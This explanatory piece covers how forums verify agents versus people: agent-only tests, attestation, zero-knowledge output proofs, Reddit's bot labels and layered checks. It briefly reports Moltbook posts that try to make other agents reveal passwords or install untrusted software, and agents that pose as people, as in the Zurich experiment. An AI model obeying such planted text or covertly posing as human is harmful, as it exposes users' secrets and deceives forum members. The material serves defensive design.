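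A person can pass a test meant for agents by having an agent solve it, just as an agent can pass a CAPTCHA by hiring a person. The person's method is cheaper, because the agent has to pay somebody for half a minute of work, while the person can use an agent that is already on their laptop. BOTCHA depends on people doing this. Its page invites visitors who decide to sign the site's guestbook to paste a request into any AI agent, which then solves the challenge and signs for them.

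Repeating the test before every post, as Moltbook did with its puzzle, prevents a person from passing once and then posting by hand. But a person can still tell the agent to solve each test and then publish a text they supply word for word. A pass therefore shows that the account had access to a capable model at that moment, but not that the model decided what to post.

There are many intermediate cases between an owner dictating a post and an agent acting independently. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* observes that people can always ask their AIs to post for them, and that some may say only "Post about whatever you want". An owner can also write the agent's beliefs and personality into a settings file once and never intervene again. For this reason, 10a Labs describes Moltbook's agents as closer to directed personas than to independent actors. An article in MIT Technology Review, quoted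 in Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026), called even the posts that bots wrote "more puppetry than autonomy". Every agent starts with some instruction, so a forum that wants only "autonomous" agents first has to say how much instruction from an owner it will accept.

### How attestation works

A forum can ask for a remote attestation of the software behind an account instead of testing what the account can do. This relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor. The chip encrypts the area's memory and is designed to prevent anything else on the machine, including the operating system and its administrator, from reading or changing what runs there.

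When software is loaded into the protected area, the chip calculates a hash of it, called the measurement. Changing a single character of the software produces a completely different measurement. The chip then puts the measurement into a report and signs it:

report = (h, n, b, v), signature = Sign(a, report)

Here h is the measurement, n is a fresh random number from the forum, b is a hash of the public key the agent will use for posting, and v is the version of the chip's built-in software. The chip's signing key, a, has a certificate from the manufacturer.

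Take a gardening forum that allows agents to post frost warnings, provided that they run version 2.3 of a certain open-source program. The forum has compiled the program itself and knows that its measurement begins with 5d0c. One exchange would run like this:

1. An agent asks to join. The forum replies with a random number, 8e41, which is valid for one minute.
2. Inside the protected area, the program creates a pair of keys for posting. The private key stays there. The hash of the public key begins with a7f2.
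3. The program passes 8e41 and a7f2 to the chip. The chip adds the measurement, 5d0c, and its own version number, and signs the report.
4. The agent sends the forum the report, the signature, the public key and the chip's certificate.
5. The forum checks that the certificate comes from the manufacturer, that the manufacturer has not revoked it, that the signature is valid and that the chip's version is not out of date.
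6. The forum checks that the report contains the number it has just sent and a measurement on its list. It also hashes the public key and gets a7f2, as in the report.
7. Everything matches, so the forum registers the public key and accepts posts that carry a valid signature from it.

A report recorded yesterday would contain the wrong random number, and altering the program would change the measurement. Someone who intercepted a valid report could not use it to register their own key, because that key would not hash to a7f2.

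The forum now knows that a program with the measurement 5d0c controls the account's posting key and runs on a chip the manufacturer vouches for. Whether this means an agent runs the account depends on what the program does, so somebody the forum trusts has to read its source code. Each update changes the measurement, so the forum has to review the new version or lock out agents that install it.

### What the measurement leaves out

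Many agents send their text to a model on another company's servers, so a measurement of the agent's program doesn't cover the model. To cover it, that company would also have to run the model in protected hardware and supply its own report. Recent data-centre chips from Nvidia make this possible. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024), a benchmark study, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests to a language model.

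Files that the program reads after it starts are harder to deal with. *Autoreflection* describes how OpenClaw agents load their personality and memories from text files that both the agents and their owners can edit. The agents also download Moltbook's checklist every 30 minutes. When the site redesigned that checklist around 1 March, posts per day fell by 48%, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. A measurement of the OpenClaw program would not have shown changes to any of these files. A forum could require a program that includes such files in its report, but it would then need to review an agent's memories every time they changed.

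An ordinary agent program also accepts messages from its owner. If the owner types "post this" followed by a paragraph, the program will sign the paragraph with its attested key. The forum could admit only programs that take no input except the forum's threads. Even then, the owner could steer the agent, for example by using a second account to ask it a question in a thread.

The owner can also choose among the agent's drafts. An owner could have an attested agent write 16 replies and send only one to the forum, as in the Zurich experiment on r/changemyview. Each reply would have a valid signature, and nobody on the forum would know about the other 15. A program that numbers its replies would reveal the gaps, unless the owner can restart it from an earlier state or run several copies.

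Attestation doesn't show that an agent is safe to have on the forum, either. 10a Labs classified 18.28% of 228,684 Moltbook posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious. The worst tried to get other agents to reveal passwords or install untrusted software. An agent with a perfect report can read such a post and obey it. Its measurement stays the same, because following text it reads is what the program always does.

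### Proofs that a model produced a text

A zero-knowledge proof, the method that lets a personhood credential hide its holder, can also show that a model produced a text. It doesn't depend on special hardware. The company that owns the model first publishes a commitment c, a short code that fixes the model's weights W without revealing them. For a prompt x and an output y, it then proves this statement:

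there are weights W such that Commit(W) = c and f_W(x) = y

where f_W is the calculation that the model performs. Anyone can check the proof, and the weights stay secret. The company can't substitute a cheaper model, because its weights would not match c.

The proof takes a lot of computation to produce because it has to cover billions of multiplications. zkLLM, a system presented in 2024, needed up to 15 minutes on a graphics processor to produce a proof of less than 200 kilobytes for a model with 13 billion parameters. In 2025, zkGPT brought the time for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, to under 25 seconds. Newer systems should be faster, but they still need to improve a lot, as a model normally writes a forum post in seconds and Kimi K3 is more than 200 times as large as the model in the zkLLM test.

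At an assumed price of $2 an hour for a suitable processor, 15 minutes of proving adds 50 cents to the cost of each post. That might be acceptable for a legal document or a disputed exam, but hardly for an ordinary comment. Attestation adds almost nothing to the cost of a post once the agent has registered its key.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it relies on | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-only test | The account had quick access to a capable model | People reading more slowly than models | Under a minute |
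| Remote attestation | A known program on a genuine chip holds the posting key | The chip and its manufacturer | Seconds, once per key |
| Zero-knowledge proof of output | A known model produced this text from this prompt | Mathematics that nobody is known to have broken | Minutes per post for a mid-sized model |

The proof doesn't show who wrote the prompt. If a person writes a paragraph and puts "Repeat the following paragraph exactly" before it in the prompt, the output will be the person's own words, and the proof will still be valid. The forum can ask to see the prompt, but a person could have written it to look like something an agent would produce. Models also choose words partly at random, so the proof has to fix the random numbers. Otherwise the account's owner can keep generating replies until one says what they want, and then prove only that one.

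### When the hardware fails

Attestation fails if somebody extracts a chip's signing key. The thief can then sign a report containing any measurement and any posting key, without running the program. A forum can't distinguish these reports from real ones, and the thief could use a single signing key to certify thousands of accounts until the manufacturer learns of the theft and revokes the key.

Researchers have recovered the keys that sign attestation reports more than once. In 2018 the Foreshadow attack did so through a flaw in the way Intel's processors work ahead of the current instruction. Intel corrected the flaw with updates, so a forum has to check the version number in a report. TEE.fail, published in October 2025, recovered signing keys from fully updated Intel machines by attaching equipment that cost less than $1,000 to a server's memory. It also showed that the attack undermined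 the protections of AMD's processors and Nvidia's graphics chips.

Attacks of the second kind need physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD regard them as outside what their technology is meant to prevent. That is reasonable for the usual customer, a company that rents a server and wants to hide its data from the server's owner. A forum is in a worse position, because the person with a motive to cheat may own the computer and have as long as they need to open it. Reports from a large cloud provider's machines would deserve more trust than reports from a computer at someone's home, but a standard report doesn't prove where the machine is.

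The forum also depends on the handful of chip makers that issue and revoke the certificates. A dishonest employee or a government order could produce a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist, much as a dishonest credential issuer can enrol people who don't exist. A hobbyist who runs an honest agent at home might have to rent a server to join, because hardware that can protect a whole language model is found mainly in data centres. Some reports also identify the individual chip, which would let two forums recognise the same machine.

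### Why a missing attestation doesn't indicate a person

A forum for agents can refuse every account that has no valid report. It will turn away some agents with unsuitable hardware, but any account it admits will at least have the right software behind it, as long as the keys are safe.

A forum for people cannot reverse this rule and treat accounts without a report as human. Attestation lets an owner show which program is running, but it can't make an owner do so. An owner can run the same agent on an ordinary computer, or on a protected one that never sends its report. So even if attestation were free and nobody had ever broken it, a missing report, like a missing signature, wouldn't help the forum tell hostile agents from people.

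The forum could go further and require every member's phone to report that it is running the genuine forum app. That would exclude software that posts without the app, along with members whose devices are too old. But the report wouldn't show who wrote a post. A member could have an agent write posts on a laptop and copy them into the phone by hand, and the phone would still pass every check.

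## Combining the checks on a working forum

No single check is accurate enough to decide who may join a forum, but an operator can arrange several so that their mistakes do less harm. Checks that members don't notice come first, and only accounts that look suspicious have to prove anything. The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Decide which accounts are unwelcome, and why.
2. Offer a label to agents that declare themselves.
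3. Watch behaviour without interrupting anyone.
4. Ask for more proof only on suspicion.
5. Limit what unproven accounts can do.
6. Hear appeals.
7. Measure the error rates, and repeat this when models change.

Reddit, which has about 121 million daily users, has followed much of this plan since March 2026 but has published very little about its errors.

### Deciding who is unwelcome

Digg, a site where members' votes decide which stories get attention, relaunched in an open beta on 14 January 2026 and shut down two months later, according to TechSpot. 9to5Mac quotes its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, as saying that search spammers immediately noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. The company used its own tools and outside vendors and banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to Chowdhry in *Digg*. It still could not trust its votes and comments. Reuters' *Digg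 cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) adds that, besides its problem with bots, Digg had failed to find a market against established rivals.

Mezzell blamed "sophisticated AI agents and automated accounts", but the damage came from fake votes and planted links, which hired people can also supply. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes a similar problem on Reddit, where brands plant disguised advertising in the hope that chatbots will repeat it. Employees could write this advertising themselves, without AI. For both sites, a rule against fake votes and undisclosed advertising covers more of the harm than a rule against AI. A bereavement group is different, because its members come to talk to other people and may not want even a polite and helpful agent.

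The operator should publish the rule before enforcing it. The advice column *community forum moderation* (computer etiquette, 2026) discusses a moderator who removed a newcomer's apparently AI-written post, after which a crowd of new accounts defended the newcomer. The column recommends a short policy stating that the forum prefers human-written posts, allows neither bots nor multiple accounts, and will sometimes make mistakes. The ban on multiple accounts is especially useful in this case because it applies whether software or one angry person runs the new accounts.

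### Labels for declared agents

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced its scheme on 25 March under the title "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026). Automated accounts that follow the rules get an "App" label. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), the label moved from individual posts to account profiles on 31 March. One version covers apps built on Reddit's developer platform, and another covers all other permitted automation. Reddit notified accounts it had already identified and asked developers to register their existing apps. Developers who registered by the end of June could qualify for a bounty for moving their apps to the platform, which gave honest developers a reason to come forward.

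Labelling a whole account doesn't suit people who share the account with software. PPC Land gives the example of a moderator who writes every comment in an ordinary browser but might still be labelled an app because they run a script for routine chores. To avoid this, Reddit encourages separate accounts for automation and personal use. The volunteer organiser from the earlier example would then need a second account for her Dot, and a forum that allows one account per person would have to make an exception. Labelling single messages would suit her better, but it only works with agents that sign their requests.

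### Watching first, asking later

Suppose 10,000 new accounts include 200 agents. A passive check catches 80% of the agents and wrongly flags 3% of the people, so it flags 160 agents and 294 people. Banning every flagged account would remove more people than agents, so the forum gives those accounts a second check. This could be a puzzle, which 94% of people and 74% of agents pass, or a request for a personhood credential, which 80% of people can show and 10% of agents can borrow.

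| Rule | Agents stopped | People stopped | Share of those stopped who are agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban every flagged account | 160 | 294 | 35% |
| Flagged accounts must solve a puzzle | 42 | 18 | 70% |
| Flagged accounts must show a credential | 144 | 59 | 71% |
| Flagged accounts must do both | 148 | 73 | 67% |
| Flagged accounts must do one or the other | 37 | 4 | 91% |
| Every new account must show a credential | 180 | 1,960 | 8% |

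(The puzzle rates are rounded from the TuringSpace results for GPT-6 Astra and three human players. All other rates are invented, and the table assumes that the checks make independent errors.)

Asking everyone for a credential would stop 36 more agents than asking only flagged accounts, but it would also turn away 1,901 more people. Requiring a puzzle as well as a credential isn't worthwhile, since it would stop only four more agents and turn away 14 more people. Letting flagged accounts choose between the two is easiest on members, so a quiet forum might prefer it. A forum under attack would probably require the credential, though 56 agents would still get in, 40 that the passive check missed and 16 with borrowed credentials.

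Real checks often make mistakes about the same people. Suppose 60 of the 294 flagged people use assistive software, which is why the passive check flagged them, and they pass the puzzle only 40% of the time. The puzzle then stops 50 people instead of 18, and it stops more people than agents. Credentials have a similar problem, because someone who blocks fingerprinting may also refuse a face scan. If only half of the flagged people could or would show a credential, the forum would turn away 147 people along with the 144 agents.

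Agents' results on the two checks are related too. The 160 flagged agents may be the cheap ones, and if they all ran Kimi K3, which solved 32% of the TuringSpace puzzles, the puzzle would stop about 109 of them. The 40 that the first check missed probably have more careful owners, who would also choose a better model. The operator therefore needs to measure the second check's error rates on accounts that the first has flagged, because its error rates for the general public can be badly misleading.

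### Whom Reddit asks, and what it learns

Reddit also asks an account to confirm that a person is behind it only when it shows signs of automation, such as the speed at which it posts. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the first checks used passkeys and Face ID, and that Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. The company was also considering World ID. It called government ID the "least preferred" option, to be used in countries whose laws require it.

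Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* quotes Reddit as calling passkeys "a great starting point" but saying they show only that "a human probably did something". The organiser could pass a passkey check and let her Dot carry on posting. This is consistent with Reddit's stated aim of confirming that a person is behind an account, and Reddit has no sitewide ban on AI-written posts.

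In a related criticism, Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) argues that the Zurich researchers' accounts on r/changemyview would have passed verification because a researcher was behind each one, and that Reddit never asks accounts it hasn't flagged to verify. This is right about passkeys, but World ID would have been more of an obstacle if Reddit had accepted each person only once. Novaknown's claim that nobody caught the accounts goes too far, because Reddit's spam filters eventually hid 21 of them.

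Members worried more about mistakes. One said she lost an Instagram account to a false flag and couldn't recover it even with videos of herself, according to PPC Land. Others feared that opponents would report people with unpopular views, since Reddit planned to count even comments calling someone a bot as a signal. Huffman's post gave no specific safeguards against this. Such reports are weak evidence anyway, because readers often mistake people for AI. A popular member will also collect more reports than an obscure spammer, because more people see the popular member's posts.

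Huffman said verification would be rare. On a site of Reddit's size, wrongly asking even 0.1% of daily users for verification would affect about 121,000 people.

### Reddit's results so far

In June, PPC Land (2026) reported that Reddit was blocking up to 23 million views of spam a day and revoking nearly 2 million inauthentic votes. In July, Reddit said it was catching about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day and that users were seeing 20% less spam. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) says the 20% drop compares January to March 2026 with the three months before, but Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, calls it a fall from the previous year.

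If Engadget is right, the new scheme can't explain the improvement, because Huffman announced the scheme six days before the quarter ended. The more likely cause is the software that screens accounts at sign-up and looks for coordinated behaviour. The 100,000 accounts that Reddit removes each day aren't a result of the scheme either, because those removals are part of a long-standing operation.

These figures count what Reddit caught. To judge the verification scheme, outsiders would also need to know how many accounts Reddit asked for proof, how many failed, and how many of those belonged to people.

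### Limiting conduct instead

Spam does harm through volume, so a forum can reduce the harm without finding out who is human. Suppose each of the 200 agents would publish 500 posts a day. Asking flagged accounts for a credential leaves 56 agents, which publish 28,000 posts a day. Limiting all new accounts to five posts a day removes no agents but cuts their total to 1,000. Using both checks cuts it to 280. The limit also restricts newcomers who want to post more, but they can post again the next day, whereas a person without a credential may never get in.

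Limits on reach work in a similar way. A forum can ignore votes from new accounts, keep their posts off the front page, or mark their links so that search engines give them little or no credit. Marking links this way would have removed much of the spammers' reward on Digg. The moderator facing a crowd of new defenders could bar accounts less than a week old from the argument without deciding whether they were agents or the newcomer's friends.

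An attacker can respond by opening more accounts. Getting back to 28,000 posts a day under the limit would take 5,600 accounts, which would cost about $520 at the 9.3 cents Novaknown found new Reddit accounts selling for. Accounts from 2022 cost 55.5 cents, so a rule based on age alone adds less than 50 cents to the price of each. A single post from an account with a good score from other members' votes cost $15. Standing earned within one community should therefore be a better basis for lifting limits than account age.

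Limits on conduct work better when harm depends on volume or reach, when people do the same harm as agents, or when many members can't prove that they are human. They do little against an account that can do harm with only a few messages. The Zurich accounts each commented about once every two or three days, well below any reasonable limit, and a scammer may need only one private conversation. A poll also needs a stronger check, because it has to count each person once.

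### Appeals

People blocked by a check need a prompt way to appeal. Discourse, a company that makes forum software, promises on its own forum to review appeals within seven days. If an appeal succeeds, the company restores the content and removes any penalty.

Rerunning the same check is a poor way to decide an appeal because it will probably repeat any mistake. A different moderator should look for different evidence, such as a member who vouches for the person. A well-written appeal shouldn't count for much, because agents write well too. If everyone stopped by the credential check in the example appealed, 144 of the 203 appeals would come from agents, and a moderator who believed every appeal would let all those agents through.

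When a case is doubtful, the moderator can restore the account with a newcomer's limits instead of making a final decision. An agent let back in by mistake could then make at most five posts a day, whereas a mistaken ban would remove a real person from the forum.

### Small forums, large platforms and chat servers

| Step | Small forum | Large platform | Chat server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A member registers the agent and answers for it | Developers register their apps | The chat service's own bot label |
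| Passive watching | Moderators read first posts | Software compares accounts across the site | Software looks for bursts of arrivals and repeated messages |
| Proof on suspicion | An email exchange, or a member who vouches | A choice of credentials | A conversation in a newcomers' channel |
| Limits | Moderators approve the first few posts | New accounts' votes don't count | One channel, slow posting and no private messages |
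| Appeals | Another moderator, by email | Paid reviewers with a deadline | A contact address outside the server |

At the example's rates, a forum with 20 newcomers a week would flag about one of them. A moderator can write to that person without the forum having to buy anything, but the work still adds up for volunteers. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026), a moderator of the Reddit community AskHistorians, calls the job of keeping a community human "as grueling as it is fraught". Gilbert credits moderators with part of the difference between Reddit, where estimates put AI-generated content at around 5%, and LinkedIn, where it may reach 40%. But the sites differ in many other ways, and these figures are shares of content, not of accounts.

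A platform with 100,000 new accounts a day would flag about 4,540 of them and turn away nearly 590 people daily for lack of a credential. If half of those people appealed and each case took ten minutes, reviewers would need 49 hours every day, not counting appeals from agents. The platform has the advantage of seeing patterns across accounts. Volunteer moderators on Reddit can now see less of these patterns because members can hide their posting history. Moderators say that bot farms exploit this, and one proposed making accounts wait a year before they can hide any of their history.

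Members of a chat server read messages within seconds, so limits have to apply before a newcomer's first message. Administrators usually can't see network addresses or browser details, which stay with the company that runs the service. They also can't read private messages between members, so it makes sense to keep newcomers from sending them.

### Auditing the system

To measure the detection rate, the operator needs accounts it knows are agents. It can plant its own if the moderators agree and members know about the test in advance. The Zurich researchers neither got the moderators' agreement nor told members beforehand. Planted agents should post harmless material, without invented traumas, in threads set aside for the test, and the operator should identify them afterwards. The announcement won't affect a browser check, but it will make members more suspicious, so they will file more bot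 reports than usual during the test.

The agents should include some that are undisguised and some told to pose as people. Both groups should run in new and long-used browsers, with a separate result for each kind of agent. If the check flags 40 of 50 agents of one kind, its detection rate for that kind is probably between 67% and 89%.

Outsiders sometimes expose accounts that the operator can then look up in its own records to test its checks. In 2018, Reddit banned 944 accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. Novaknown notes that 282 of them had earned points from other members, and that routine moderation had already removed 145 of those 282, or 51%. For the Zurich accounts, the figure was 21 of 34, or 62%. Neither group was a random sample, but neither was designed to favor Reddit's detection systems.

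The operator can again estimate the false positive rate from members whom the moderators know personally. If the passive check flags nine of 300 such members, the estimated rate is 3%, as in the example, with a 95% interval of about 1.6% to 5.6%. The number of people flagged among 9,800 could therefore be anywhere from about 160 to 550. Successful appeals can't replace this sample, because many people who are turned away leave without appealing.

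The check may also wrongly flag members of one group far more often than average. If 30 of the 300 use assistive software and account for six of the nine flags, their false positive rate is 20%, compared with 1.1% for everyone else. A group of 30 is small, but even the low end of its interval is about 9%, high enough to justify exempting these members or offering them another route. The operator should also calculate separate rates for people who write in a second language, use privacy tools or share a network address. It should ask for volunteers from each group, because guessing who is disabled would be unreliable and intrusive.

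After each major model release, the operator should rerun the planted agents with the new model and recalculate the table. If the new model solves 94% of the puzzles, the same share as people, the puzzle will stop about ten agents and 18 people, and the forum should drop it.
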